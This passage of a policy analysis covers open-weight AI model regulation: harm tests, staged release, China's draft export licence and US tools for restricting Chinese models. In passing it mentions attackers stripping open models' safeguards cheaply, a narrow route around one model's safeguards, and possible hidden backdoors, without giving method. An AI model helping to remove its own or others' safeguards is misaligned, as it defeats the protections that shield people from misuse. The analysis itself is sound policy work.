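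Supporters of an exemption reply that publishing a model already serves some of the purpose of testing, because anyone can examine it, and universities and rival companies may find problems that a government laboratory would miss. They also worry that a small laboratory may struggle to pay for an assessment that Google could easily afford. These are good reasons to keep the test cheap and to exempt weak models, but poor reasons to exempt a model that may be dangerous, because outsiders begin examining the weights only after publication, when it is too late to stop the release.

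The more serious objection is that a test can be the same for everyone and still work as a ban on open weights. Suppose two equally capable models, one closed and one open, would each enable 100 serious break-ins a year without safeguards. The closed developer's filters and account closures prevent 90, so its model enables 10. The open model enables all 100, because attackers remove its safeguards. If the law allows up to 20, the closed model passes, but the open one could pass only if it were much worse at hacking.

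In this example, though, the test is fair because it measures harm, and the two models differ in how much harm they would do. A test of ability alone would give both models the same result, so it would have to either ban a closed model that its developer can control or allow an open one that nobody can control. If no open-weight model above some level of ability can pass the harm test, the law bans open weights above that level, and its supporters should say so and defend the ban with evidence about harm.

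The objection is stronger against laws that require particular methods. If a law required every developer to verify its users and be able to withdraw its model, no open-weight developer could comply, even one that had removed the dangerous knowledge so thoroughly that nobody could restore it. Lawmakers can avoid this by setting a limit on harm and letting developers choose how to stay within it. The July FRONTIER text comes fairly close, because it weighs a model's benefits against its catastrophic risks. An open-weight developer could count hospitals' ability to run its model privately among the benefits, although a large enough risk of a pandemic would outweigh them.

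The limit also matters. If the law in the example allowed no break-ins, the closed model would fail too. A regulator that excused the closed model's 10 break-ins as unavoidable but allowed the open model none would be favouring closed developers, even if both models had taken the same test.

### Staged release, vetted access and delay

Staged release gives governments an option between immediate publication and a permanent ban. In 2019, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages, starting with a version less than a tenth the size of the largest. It released the largest version nine months later, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The case shows that a developer can collect evidence between stages, but it proves little about safety because GPT-2 was weak by today's standards.

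Today the first stage of release is usually hosted access, which lets people use a model without downloading its weights. The British and American testing institutes published their preliminary assessment of Kimi K3's hacking ability in the eleven days between its launch and the planned release of its weights. That was enough time for a first look at one kind of danger, but probably not for thorough fine-tuning or a laboratory study of novices. If a law required three months of hosted access, testers could do much more, and the developer could study real attempts at misuse. But a patient criminal would wait for the weights, so three months with little sign of misuse would be weak evidence that publishing them was safe.

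A developer could also share the weights only with recipients it has checked. An approved bank could still run a powerful model privately, but the weights could leak. In February 2023, Meta offered its first Llama model to researchers who applied for it, and somebody posted the weights online within about a week. The risk grows quickly with the number of recipients. If each has a 1% chance of leaking the weights in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 10% with 10 recipients and 87% with 200.

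Vetted access therefore suits a small group, such as outside testers and the companies that maintain important software. The July FRONTIER text allows access for testers, because sharing a model mainly so that others can develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment. Vetted access is generally a poor substitute for open weights, since most students and small companies would never be approved.

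A fixed delay behind the frontier is the simplest of these designs, and it does not require the government to decide whether a particular model is dangerous. But if open-weight developers could publish only six months after a closed model reached the same level, their release dates would depend on their closed competitors. If OpenAI held a model back for safety reasons, as it did with GPT-6.1 Astra, open-weight developers might have to wait longer too. An open-weight developer that overtook everyone could not publish until six months after a closed company caught up.

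Lawmakers could avoid this by starting the six-month wait when any developer, including the one that wants to publish, first offers hosted access to a model of that ability. A developer in the lead could then start its own wait by selling access, and earn money until it could publish. Meanwhile, defenders could use the model to look for flaws in their software.

For hacking, this combination seems better than either immediate publication or an indefinite ban, if the government can enforce its rules on the developer and no equally capable model is already public. It doesn't solve the problem of biological risks. A model that gave novices decisive help with a pathogen should fail its test and stay unpublished until someone could remove that ability or defend against it.

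## China's draft licence for exporting its strongest models

Only a government with power over the developer can delay, test or stop a release, and for the strongest open-weight models that government is China's. China's commerce and science ministries took a first formal step on October 16, 2026, when their Announcement No. 48 proposed adding 40 technologies to a catalogue of those that companies may export only with a licence or not at all. Twenty-three of the 40 concern AI, including the strongest large language models.

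The announcement, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (MOFCOM, the commerce ministry, 2026), invited comments on the draft catalogue until November 15. It also orders exporters of the listed technologies to register with the ministry from the day of publication until the revised catalogue takes effect. The licence is still a proposal, but registration is already compulsory, even for exports that were under way on October 16. The ministries do not appear to have published a final catalogue by early December.

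### What counts as an export

Xie and Huang (2026) report in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, written for the state news agency Xinhua, that the draft would prohibit 14 of the 40 technologies and restrict the other 26. Companies could not export a prohibited technology and would need a licence to export a restricted one. The prohibited items include models trained on "core data", a legal category for data that bears on national security, the backbone of the economy or other major public interests. The draft would restrict large models that meet any of its tests of compute, size or rank. It would also restrict some chip designs and the technology for linking more than 10,000 AI chips, according to Token Runner.

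The ministry told reporters that it counts moving restricted technology out of China as an export. Ifeng's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) carries its answers in full. When a bank in Nairobi uses a Chinese model through an API, the weights stay in China, so the ministry does not count this as exporting the model. If the developer installs the weights on the bank's own machines, the technology has left China and the developer needs a licence. An open-weight release also sends the weights abroad, since anyone can download them.

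| How a Chinese developer supplies a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| API, app, website or online software service | Outside the controls |
| Lightweight version on the user's own device | Outside the controls |
| Weights on the developer's own cloud abroad | Covered, but can qualify for an automatic licence |
| Weights on a foreign customer's machines | Covered, normally with an ordinary licence |
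| New open-weight release | Covered, but can qualify for an automatic licence |
| Weights that are already public | Outside the controls |

The ministry doesn't apply its test quite consistently, since a lightweight version on a laptop abroad has also left China. Officials presumably think such versions are too weak to matter.

The exemption for hosted access also covers only restricted models, so a developer could not use it to sell access to a model trained on core data. Token Runner's translation of the prohibited item specifically mentions models trained on such data and then offered as a service.

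The registration duty also applies when ownership or control of a technology in China passes to a foreign party, so an American company's purchase of Moonshot could count as an export even if no files were sent abroad. Ting Peng, a trade lawyer cited in China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026), warns that the requirement could affect investments and corporate deals as well as ordinary technology transfers.

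### The automatic licence for open releases

The draft makes two concessions to open-weight models. It excludes technology that is already public, whether through open-source release or academic papers. A Chinese cloud company could therefore install Kimi K3, which Moonshot published in July, for the bank in Nairobi without a licence, but it would need one for an unpublished model of the same strength. The exemption makes sense because the bank could download Kimi K3 itself.

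New releases are not exempt, but they can get automatic licences, according to the summary of the draft in Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026). An ordinary licence can take up to nine weeks, not counting negotiations with the foreign buyer. Under China's long-standing rules on technology exports, the ministry has up to 30 working days to decide whether an exporter may negotiate, and up to 15 more after the two sides sign a contract to decide on the licence itself. A developer that publishes weights has no buyer with whom to sign the contract this process requires.

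In trade law, an automatic licence is one that the authorities grant to everyone who applies correctly, mainly so that they can track what companies are trading. The ministry says the process would "basically" let companies export open-source releases as soon as they report them. An open-weight developer would have to tell the government before publishing a model, but would not have to justify the release. The procedure, as the ministry describes it, does not require anyone to test whether the model can break into a network.

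This is much weaker than the licensing system in Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act, which requires testing before approval. But it would give Beijing advance notice of Chinese companies' strongest open-weight releases. The voluntary American review reportedly exempts American companies' open-weight models, so Washington may get no advance notice of them.

The automatic licence would not cover prohibited technologies, which in the draft include AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code. The ministry's answers describe technology that does this autonomously, which suggests specialised hacking tools. But Kimi K3.1 Pro can carry out whole attacks on simulated networks, and it refused none of AISI's requests. If officials read the ban broadly, it could stop the release of any strong general-purpose model.

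### From registration to download

Suppose MiniMax wants to publish the weights of a new model while registration is the only requirement in force. It first decides whether the model is on the list, because the ministry leaves that to exporters. If it is, MiniMax fills in an online form with details of the exporter and the recipient, the destination, the technology, its intended use and the expected value of the deal. The form is poorly suited to an open release, since anyone with an internet connection can be a recipient and the price is usually zero.

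On October 23, MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had completed registration for the open-source release and overseas licensing of some of its models, according to Token Runner. The evening before, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV wrote that both DeepSeek and MiniMax had "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights", as quoted in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026). If that is right, registration took less than a week.

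The announcement only requires companies to register and sets out no way for the ministry to refuse, though the wording makes registration sound like approval. The two cases are evidence that the paperwork is quick, but not that anyone in the government has examined the models and found them safe. The evidence on DeepSeek is also weaker, since it comes only from the CCTV-linked account and the company did not immediately answer Reuters' questions.

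Once the new catalogue takes effect, MiniMax would need a licence, most likely an automatic one, before uploading the weights. After the upload, the model would be public and the controls would no longer apply to it, so the ministry's only chance to step in would be just before publication.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model in the world, is a better test of how much the new duty slows releases. Moonshot published its weights under the interim rules on November 4, nineteen days after registration became compulsory. The model's 2.8 trillion parameters exceed the draft's size limit, so Moonshot should have registered it first. Whatever happened in private, the weights came out by the date Moonshot had promised, so there was no visible delay.

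### The official reasons

The ministry calls the revision routine. It has revised the catalogue several times since 2001, and says the new version is not aimed at any country and leaves most AI technology free to export. It defends the revision mainly on security grounds, arguing that hostile groups could use AI to generate malicious code against critical infrastructure, defence companies and government systems, and that AI should stay under human control. It says the automatic licences are meant to encourage open source.

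State media add an economic reason. Chinese analysts in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) say that China, which once depended on imported technology, now exports its own and should keep its core technologies from leaking.

The security argument supports the ban on malicious-code technology well, but it explains the licence for large models poorly. That licence involves no safety test, and foreigners can still use the same models through an API, including for hacking if the developer doesn't stop them. The ministry's plan to take technologies off the list once they are no longer advanced also makes more sense for protecting a national asset than for preventing misuse. The rules for large models seem designed mostly to let Beijing track its technological lead and, if it wants to, protect it.

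The timing also strongly suggests that the United States influenced the revision. Chinese officials began closed-door talks in June on limiting foreign access to the country's best models, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. On June 12, the US Commerce Department had blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The draft came within weeks of President Xi Jinping's September visit to Washington, after which the two governments agreed to lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods and start talks on AI. Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, warned that the draft showed how fragile the trade truce was and that Washington might retaliate, according to a summary by China Money Network.

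Xi had signalled support for both openness and control in a speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17. He called for China to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing", which some observers took as a promise to keep publishing models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi next spoke of risk awareness and keeping AI secure and controllable, and closed with a warning about loss of control. The open-source slogan also predates today's language models, as it comes from a 2017 government plan. Webster concluded in August that Beijing wanted both openness and control and had not decided how to balance them. The October draft is consistent with that, because it subjects open releases to control but then permits them.

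### A closing door or a valve

One reading is that Beijing has begun to close its open models. The best evidence is the June talks, which the commerce ministry led and which involved companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report of July 7, says that officials discussed limits or licences that might cover both closed and open-weight models. They also considered making the theft or leak of AI technology an offence under the National Security Law. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), an American think tank, says the options went as far as barring public release. The consultancy Trivium China concluded in July that Beijing was moving to restrict the spread of its open models abroad while Washington was moving to restrict their entry into the United States.

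The other reading is that Beijing is making clear that it can stop the export of models, but isn't doing so. *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), a Straits Times column by Catherine Thorbecke, takes this view. Leonhard Xu of the consultancy Sinolytics similarly says that most export controls are not export bans.

The reading of the licence as a valve has better support so far. Officials had discussed barring public release, but then proposed something close to the mildest option for open models. Releases have also continued. Gradient Flow predicted that the earliest real signal would come from how the big Chinese laboratories released their next models, and Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on time with downloadable weights.

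Webster notes that Beijing could already stop a Chinese company from publishing weights, by legal or other means, and infers that it did not see Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. The draft adds advance notice, a standard procedure and a public warning to everyone who depends on the models. China has used the catalogue as leverage before. In August 2020, while the first Trump administration was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, the same two ministries added recommendation algorithms to the catalogue, which gave Beijing a say in any sale.

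China has good reasons to keep letting its developers release open models abroad. Open models have put Chinese technology into products around the world and helped Chinese start-ups attract investors and talent. Foreign users can also run them on their own chips, which helps Chinese companies that are short of chips. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* describes Beijing's support for open weights as partly a hedge against American limits on computing power. These benefits would mostly disappear if Chinese developers kept their best models to themselves.

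Webster thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are more likely than fear of dissidents to make Beijing withdraw the automatic licence. He doubts that dissidents would prompt it, because China's internet is so heavily monitored that anybody who used a model to organise a revolt would probably be traceable, and the hardware for the best models can cost millions of dollars. When he wrote, the strongest Chinese open model was Kimi K3, which was well behind the best American models at hacking. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since matched Mythos 5 on some of AISI's tests, and Beijing still let Moonshot publish it. A serious attack on a Chinese hospital or ministry with a Chinese open-weight model could quickly change Beijing's position. Officials would have a procedure ready and could probably withdraw the licence much faster than Congress could pass a law.

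### Countries that rely on Chinese models

Hedlin (2026) observes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. Any country that wants to run a strong model on its own computers therefore probably depends on decisions in Beijing. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (2026) connects the draft licence to AI sovereignty, a country's ability to use AI on its own terms.

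If Kenya's health ministry ran Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own machines and Beijing stopped all further releases, the ministry would keep its copy but would not get later versions. It could switch to Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, so its initial loss would be about three months of progress. That loss would grow if American companies published less, by choice or because Washington restricted them too.

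The ministry could still use newer Chinese models through an API, since the controls would not cover hosted access. But it might then have to send patients' records to a Chinese company's servers, and the company could cut off the service. American hosted models carry similar risks.

Lawfare compares the spread of Chinese open-weight models with that of Chinese telecom equipment, which was heavily subsidised and which some countries later found they could not do without. Ethiopia took years to regain some control over its network, and did so only by bringing in a second supplier, also Chinese. The comparison is fair for future versions of the models, but less so for those a country already has, because replacing a model is usually far easier than replacing a national phone network. Gradient Flow advises anyone whose product depends on a Chinese open model to keep a backup provider and to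 avoid software that works with only one family of models. A start-up can follow this advice easily, but a government that has fine-tuned a model on its own languages and laws would have to repeat some of that work to switch.

Beijing could also treat countries differently when it licenses the installation of unpublished models, because each licence names a recipient and a country. The ministry promises easier terms for some technology exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China proposed in 2025. To favour members with its best models, Beijing would have to stop publishing them, because people everywhere can download an open release.

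## United States powers to block the use of foreign models

Once the Chinese government has allowed a model's release, the US government can only restrict how people use it. Congress has passed no general law for that purpose, so officials would have to adapt powers designed for telecom equipment, antivirus software and the bank accounts of hostile governments. Several of these powers would not cover an American who downloads a model for free.

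| Tool | Who can use it | Does it reach a free download? | Use against Chinese developers by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Commerce Department, through a committee of agencies | No | Z.ai on the list since January 2025, DeepSeek approved for it but not added |
| Sanctions | President and Treasury | Unclear | Threatened |
| Supply-chain rules | Commerce Department | Yes, on paper | Draft rules in 2025, then dropped |
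| Procurement bans | Congress and federal agencies | Only for the government and its contractors | In force at the Pentagon and intelligence agencies |
| Liability for hosts | Congress, perhaps the president | No | Considered in 2025, then dropped |
| Official warnings | Security agencies | Only by persuasion | One in September 2026, about distillation |

### The Entity List

The Entity List is a blacklist of foreign companies, but the duty it creates falls on their suppliers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), a committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, chooses the companies. Anyone who wants to send one of them an item covered by the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the Commerce Department's main export rules, then needs a licence. For the latest listings,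 officials will presume that licence applications should be denied.

An American who downloads weights from a listed company receives something but sends nothing, so a listing does not forbid the download. The Commerce Department put Z.ai on the list in January 2025, when the company was better known as Zhipu, for helping to modernise China's military. Eighteen months later, Hugging Face, an American company, used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in on its own systems, and CAISI, which belongs to the same department, tested the model on its own servers. (The rumours of 2026 were about new listings for companies accused of distillation.)

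Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) says a listing would effectively cut off American access without a licence. That overstates the legal effect, though perhaps not the practical one, because many companies would rather avoid a blacklisted supplier than pay for legal advice on how they may still use its products. A customer that wanted Moonshot's engineers to help install a model might also have to send them software or technical information that needs a licence.

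DeepSeek came close to joining Z.ai on the US export blacklist. The Next Web's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, citing Reuters, reports that an interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies in 2025, but that the administration held off because it was wary of raising tensions. In November 2026, the department listed seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, citing the risk that they would divert advanced chips. The seven included a subsidiary of Alibaba, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026), but not DeepSeek or Moonshot.

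### Sanctions

Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the president can declare an emergency over a foreign threat, and the Treasury can then freeze a company's American assets and forbid Americans to deal with it. If the Treasury did this to Moonshot, American customers could not buy hosted access from the company, and American cloud companies could not sell it computing power.

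It is less clear whether sanctions would apply to somebody who downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro from Hugging Face, because no money changes hands and Moonshot may not know who the user is. The Act also exempts "information or informational materials" from most of these powers, and lawyers could dispute whether the model's 2.8 trillion weights qualify. Large companies would find sanctions harder to avoid. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on China, says that new licences from Chinese developers require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. An American company could not sign one with a developer under sanctions.

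The Treasury does not appear to have acted on Scott Bessent's July threat, but Congress may push it to do so. PixelMind AI's *Congress Pushes to Sanction Chinese Firms Stealing American AI Models* describes H.R. 8283, Representative Bill Huizenga's bill to punish foreign companies that extract capabilities from American models. The bill would punish developers for how they trained a model, whether or not they published it.

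### Supply-chain rules

The Commerce Department's supply-chain rules come closest to letting the government ban a model outright. They stem from an executive order that President Trump signed in 2019, during the campaign against the Chinese telecom company Huawei. The commerce secretary can prohibit or attach conditions to a transaction in information technology if the technology comes from a company under a foreign adversary's control or jurisdiction and poses an undue or unacceptable risk. Because the rules count installing and using technology as transactions, the secretary could in principle forbid an American insurer to run Kimi on its own machines, even if no sale had taken place.

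In June 2024, the department used this power against Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. It banned new sales, and then updates from late September, but told existing users that they would face no penalty for continuing to use the software. This was fairly effective at ending its use, because antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates. Model weights keep working without updates, so a ban that spared existing users would leave every downloaded copy of Kimi usable. To enforce a ban on existing users as well, officials would have to find out who had a copy.

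### Procurement bans

Congress has been much more willing to restrict the government's own use of foreign models. Section 1532 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, bars the Pentagon from using or acquiring certain foreign AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* says that this includes systems from DeepSeek, its parent High Flyer, and China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Because the ban covers use as well as purchase, it also applies to free downloads of DeepSeek's models. A separate section bars DeepSeek from the intelligence agencies' systems, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*.

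The Pentagon ban also binds contractors, and the defence secretary can waive it case by case for purposes such as scientific research (WilmerHale, *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity*, 2025). The law firm Freshfields describes it as a ban on using such AI while performing defence or intelligence contracts, and compares it to the 2019 ban on Huawei equipment. On that reading, an engine maker could not use DeepSeek to write software for a fighter jet, but its commercial division could probably use it to write software for airliners. Some companies will find it simpler to ban the model everywhere than to separate the two kinds of work.

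Two proposals would widen these bans. Zhou reports that the China FIREWALL Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced on October 1, 2026, would stop all federal agencies from buying or using models from "foreign entities of concern", with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. It would also stop them from buying software that relies on such models, so an American start-up that built its product on Kimi would have to replace the model or give up federal customers. *House China panel proposes ban on federal agencies using artificial intelligence tech* (Baksh and Friedman, 2025) reports that the leaders of the House committee on China backed a similar ban in June 2025.

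The other proposal is section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill for fiscal year 2027. It names ten Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and Alibaba, and extends the Pentagon's ban to derivative models, whose weights or training outputs come substantially from a restricted model through fine-tuning, distillation, merging or quantization (shrinking a model by storing its numbers less precisely). By mid-October, the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved this bill and the House had passed its own (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*).

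Without the clause on derivatives, a contractor could evade the restriction by briefly fine-tuning Kimi and renaming it. The clause would presumably cover R1 1776, the version of DeepSeek-R1 that Perplexity retrained to remove Chinese censorship. It is much less clear whether the clause would cover an American model trained from scratch if 2% of its training data came from Kimi. That depends on what "substantially" means, and a contractor often cannot find out what data a model was trained on.

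### Liability for hosts, and official warnings

According to Axios, the White House considered an executive order in 2025 that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. An executive order cannot by itself create a new right to sue, so this one would probably have had to rely on emergency powers or a law passed by Congress.

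Such a rule could act as a de facto ban. Suppose a cloud company earns a profit of $300,000 a year hosting Kimi K3.1 Pro for a group of hospitals, and a breach caused by the model would cost them $10 million. If the host had to pay, it would lose money on average once the yearly chance of a breach exceeded 3%. Nobody can prove that a model has no backdoor, so the host could not be sure the chance was below 3%, and no honest company could give the guarantee. The rule would not cover a hospital that ran its own copy, so some customers might leave hosts, which can monitor for abuse, and run private copies that nobody monitors.

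A warning is the mildest tool because it forbids nothing, though a company that ignored one might have trouble defending itself after a breach. In 2025, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the White House's cyber director considered warning companies about threats from Chinese AI labs, which officials thought would discourage use of the labs' models. When the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA published a warning on September 8, 2026, they instead accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The accusation may embarrass an American company that uses Moonshot's Kimi, but it is not evidence that Kimi is unsafe to run.

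### Why officials held back

In July 2026, Axios described four options: the Entity List, the order on hosts, the security warning and draft supply-chain rules. Its anonymous sources said that officials who did not want regulation to stifle innovation had stopped all four in 2025. By the following summer, some of those officials had left, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, and people more worried about national security had gained influence before Moonshot launched Kimi K3.

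A US crackdown on Chinese makers of open models looked likely for about a week. On July 24, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the administration seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List. The Decoder, summarising a New York Times report, says that White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spent weeks debating how far to intervene. The options included sanctions, a blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with these makers. After an outcry from Silicon Valley, the administration backed off and turned to promoting American models.

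The secret framework for testing new models, which officials finished in August, took the same position. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the text explicitly says that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. Officials were still separately negotiating limits on the use of Chinese models.

American officials have since acted more firmly on computing power. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department's November rule restricts sales of American AI chips to third-party data centres in countries under an arms embargo and requires licences for five other countries. Chinese developers had rented such chips abroad because they could not import them. A person familiar with Z.ai's plans told Reuters that the rule could delay GLM-5.5 until the first quarter of 2027 or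 later, according to The Business Times. This is probably the most damaging American measure against Z.ai and Moonshot so far, but it affects only their future models, and anyone can still use the ones they have already published.

The two House committees published their joint report on November 20, after an investigation that included Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They found Chinese models in wide use across the American economy, with much of that use hard to track. They compare the models to Huawei's equipment, which American carriers kept buying for years because it was cheap and worked. Congress eventually had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment. The headings of the committees' recommendations include building an American alternative, finding out which models companies run and imposing costs on illicit extraction, but not a general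 ban. In December, a software trade group was still urging lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

The committees also cite a recent attack in South Korea, in which several of the country's largest banks and other financial institutions were breached over several days in late September and early October. The attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. If the reports are right, this is a far more serious case than LameHug, the 2025 malware that used an Alibaba model for simple commands. But an American rule on purchasing or hosting would not have applied to the attacker.

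### Why export law leaves published weights alone

Unpublished weights are the kind of technology that the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover, but the EAR exclude "published" technology and software, meaning anything made available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Posting a file on a website open to everyone counts as publishing it. Amazon therefore needed no export licence to publish Ergo, and now that the weights are public, anyone can send a copy to Brazil without one. The exclusion makes sense for most software, because requiring a licence for a file that anyone can download would burden honest exporters and stop few others.

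The exclusion is a regulation, and the Commerce Department can make exceptions to it. The department still controls some published encryption software, and since 2020 it has controlled certain online files for making guns with 3D printers and machine tools. It could try to add an exception for the weights of dangerous models, although that would probably be challenged in court.

In its diffusion rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration later abandoned, the Biden administration chose to restrict only the weights of powerful closed models. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, companies could not export such weights to countries in the lowest of three tiers. Elsewhere, only companies based in the top tier could store them, and only in data centres that met strict security standards.

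### The directive to Anthropic

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department applied export law to two closed models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and required the company to cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says the company had about 90 minutes to comply. It had no way to check each user's nationality in that time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

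Anthropic disagreed with the government about the danger. It said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow way around Fable's safeguards, which was to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor, already known flaws, and said other public models could find them too. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but if its account is accurate, this was weak evidence for withdrawing a product from hundreds of millions of people.

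The department acted through an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. It had sent such letters to Nvidia about chips. The procedure is much lighter than the one for the Entity List, so shutting down an American company's best models took less deliberation than blacklisting DeepSeek would have. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the letter had gone through no interagency review and needed none, according to S&P Global (2026).

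Lutnick first eased the controls by letting a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, according to Tech Policy Press. He withdrew the controls on June 30, after 18 days.

### Whether hosted access is an export

The retreat left open whether a company exports anything when someone abroad prompts an American model and gets an answer, a question the Harvard Law Review calls unsettled. The case against calling this an export is that the weights never leave the company's servers and the user receives only text. In a 2009 opinion on cloud computing, the Commerce Department also treated providing computing power over a network as a service outside the Export Administration Regulations.

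The government could reply that a model's answers may themselves be controlled technology. This holds for some answers, such as an explanation of how to design a restricted chip, but the letter covered all of them, including cooking recipes. The government could also argue that a foreign intelligence service gets most of the benefit of a model by using it, even without holding the weights. That is a good reason for Congress to control access to dangerous models, but it does not show that existing law does so. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the department's use of export law unprecedented because the department targeted the mere use of a model.

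If the department's view prevails, American law will be nearly the reverse of China's draft, since the department could control hosted access but not published weights. Washington might also use a similar letter to stop an American open-weight release. If the department wrote to Amazon the day before Amazon published Ergo's successor, the company could argue that uploading the weights would publish them and so take them outside the EAR. But with 90 minutes to decide, it would probably postpone the release.

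Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that the directive showed other countries that they could lose American models overnight, and so pushed them towards Chinese open-weight ones. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the directive, under a licence that lets anyone use it, and advertised access without borders. The release is weak evidence for their view, because Z.ai must have begun training the model before the directive, but the marketing is better evidence. Their broader point is persuasive, because a foreign bank that feared another such directive would have good reason to keep a copy of GLM-5.2 on its own machines. That is the kind of dependence on China that other American officials were trying to prevent.

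### Origin instead of ability

Most tools for restricting foreign models depend on who made the model. Section 1532 treats Kimi K3.1 Pro, which can break into a simulated corporate network, the same as a small Chinese model that runs on a phone and can barely summarise an email. It does not restrict a French model as capable as Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Entity List and sanctions name companies without distinguishing between their strong and weak models.

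Restricting models by country of origin, regardless of capability, makes sense as a response to hidden backdoors or dependence on a rival, because even a weak model can contain a backdoor. It makes little sense as a response to misuse. The House committees cite both concerns, warning that a Z.ai model can build complete exploits at the level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and that someone could strip its safeguards for a few thousand dollars. The same would be true of an American open-weight model of that strength, and the committees want the United States to build competitive open-weight models.

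The directive to Anthropic was a response to what a model could do, but it named two models and set no threshold that other developers could have planned around. The diffusion rule had a threshold but exempted open weights. Of the existing powers, the supply-chain rules would be the easiest to combine with a threshold, because the commerce secretary must find an undue or unacceptable risk and could base that finding on a test. A rule might forbid American companies to host any Chinese model that completes AISI's small network in at least 30% of attempts. It would not cover an equally dangerous model from France or India, because the supply-chain rules apply only to technology linked to foreign adversaries.

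## Enforcement after publication and limits set by courts

A legal power to restrict a model is of little use if officials cannot find the people who run it. A state can act at six points between a model's training and its use, but action at any one of them would fail to reach some people.

| Where a state can act | What it can do | Whom this stops | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Limit chip sales and the rental of computing power | Developers who need hundreds or thousands of chips for training | People who run a finished model on a few chips |
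| Developer | Require a test or licence, or forbid publication | Developers within its borders | Foreign developers, and everyone who already has the weights |
| Download sites | Order a site to remove the files | Casual users | People who have a copy or use a foreign site |
| Cloud hosts | Forbid them to offer the model | Customers who cannot run it themselves | People who rent an empty machine and load the weights |
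| Business customers | Fine them or cancel their contracts | Companies with lawyers and auditors | Criminals, and companies that don't know what their suppliers run |
| Individual users | Prosecute people who keep copies | The few whom police already have reason to search | Nearly everyone else |

The US government could order Hugging Face, an American company, to remove Kimi K3.1 Pro, but this would mostly inconvenience people who want the model. Alibaba runs a similar download site, ModelScope, in China, and file-sharing networks need no central site. A terabyte of weights takes about 22 hours to download on a 100-megabit home connection.

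A cloud company that offers Kimi as a service has loaded the model itself, so it can easily obey a ban, and officials can easily check that it has. A company that only rents out servers would have to look through its customers' files to find out what they are running. Governments could make cloud companies verify their customers' identities, as the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 for foreign customers. That would deter some criminals, but others would use a stolen identity or a host in another country.

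### Why large models are easier to police

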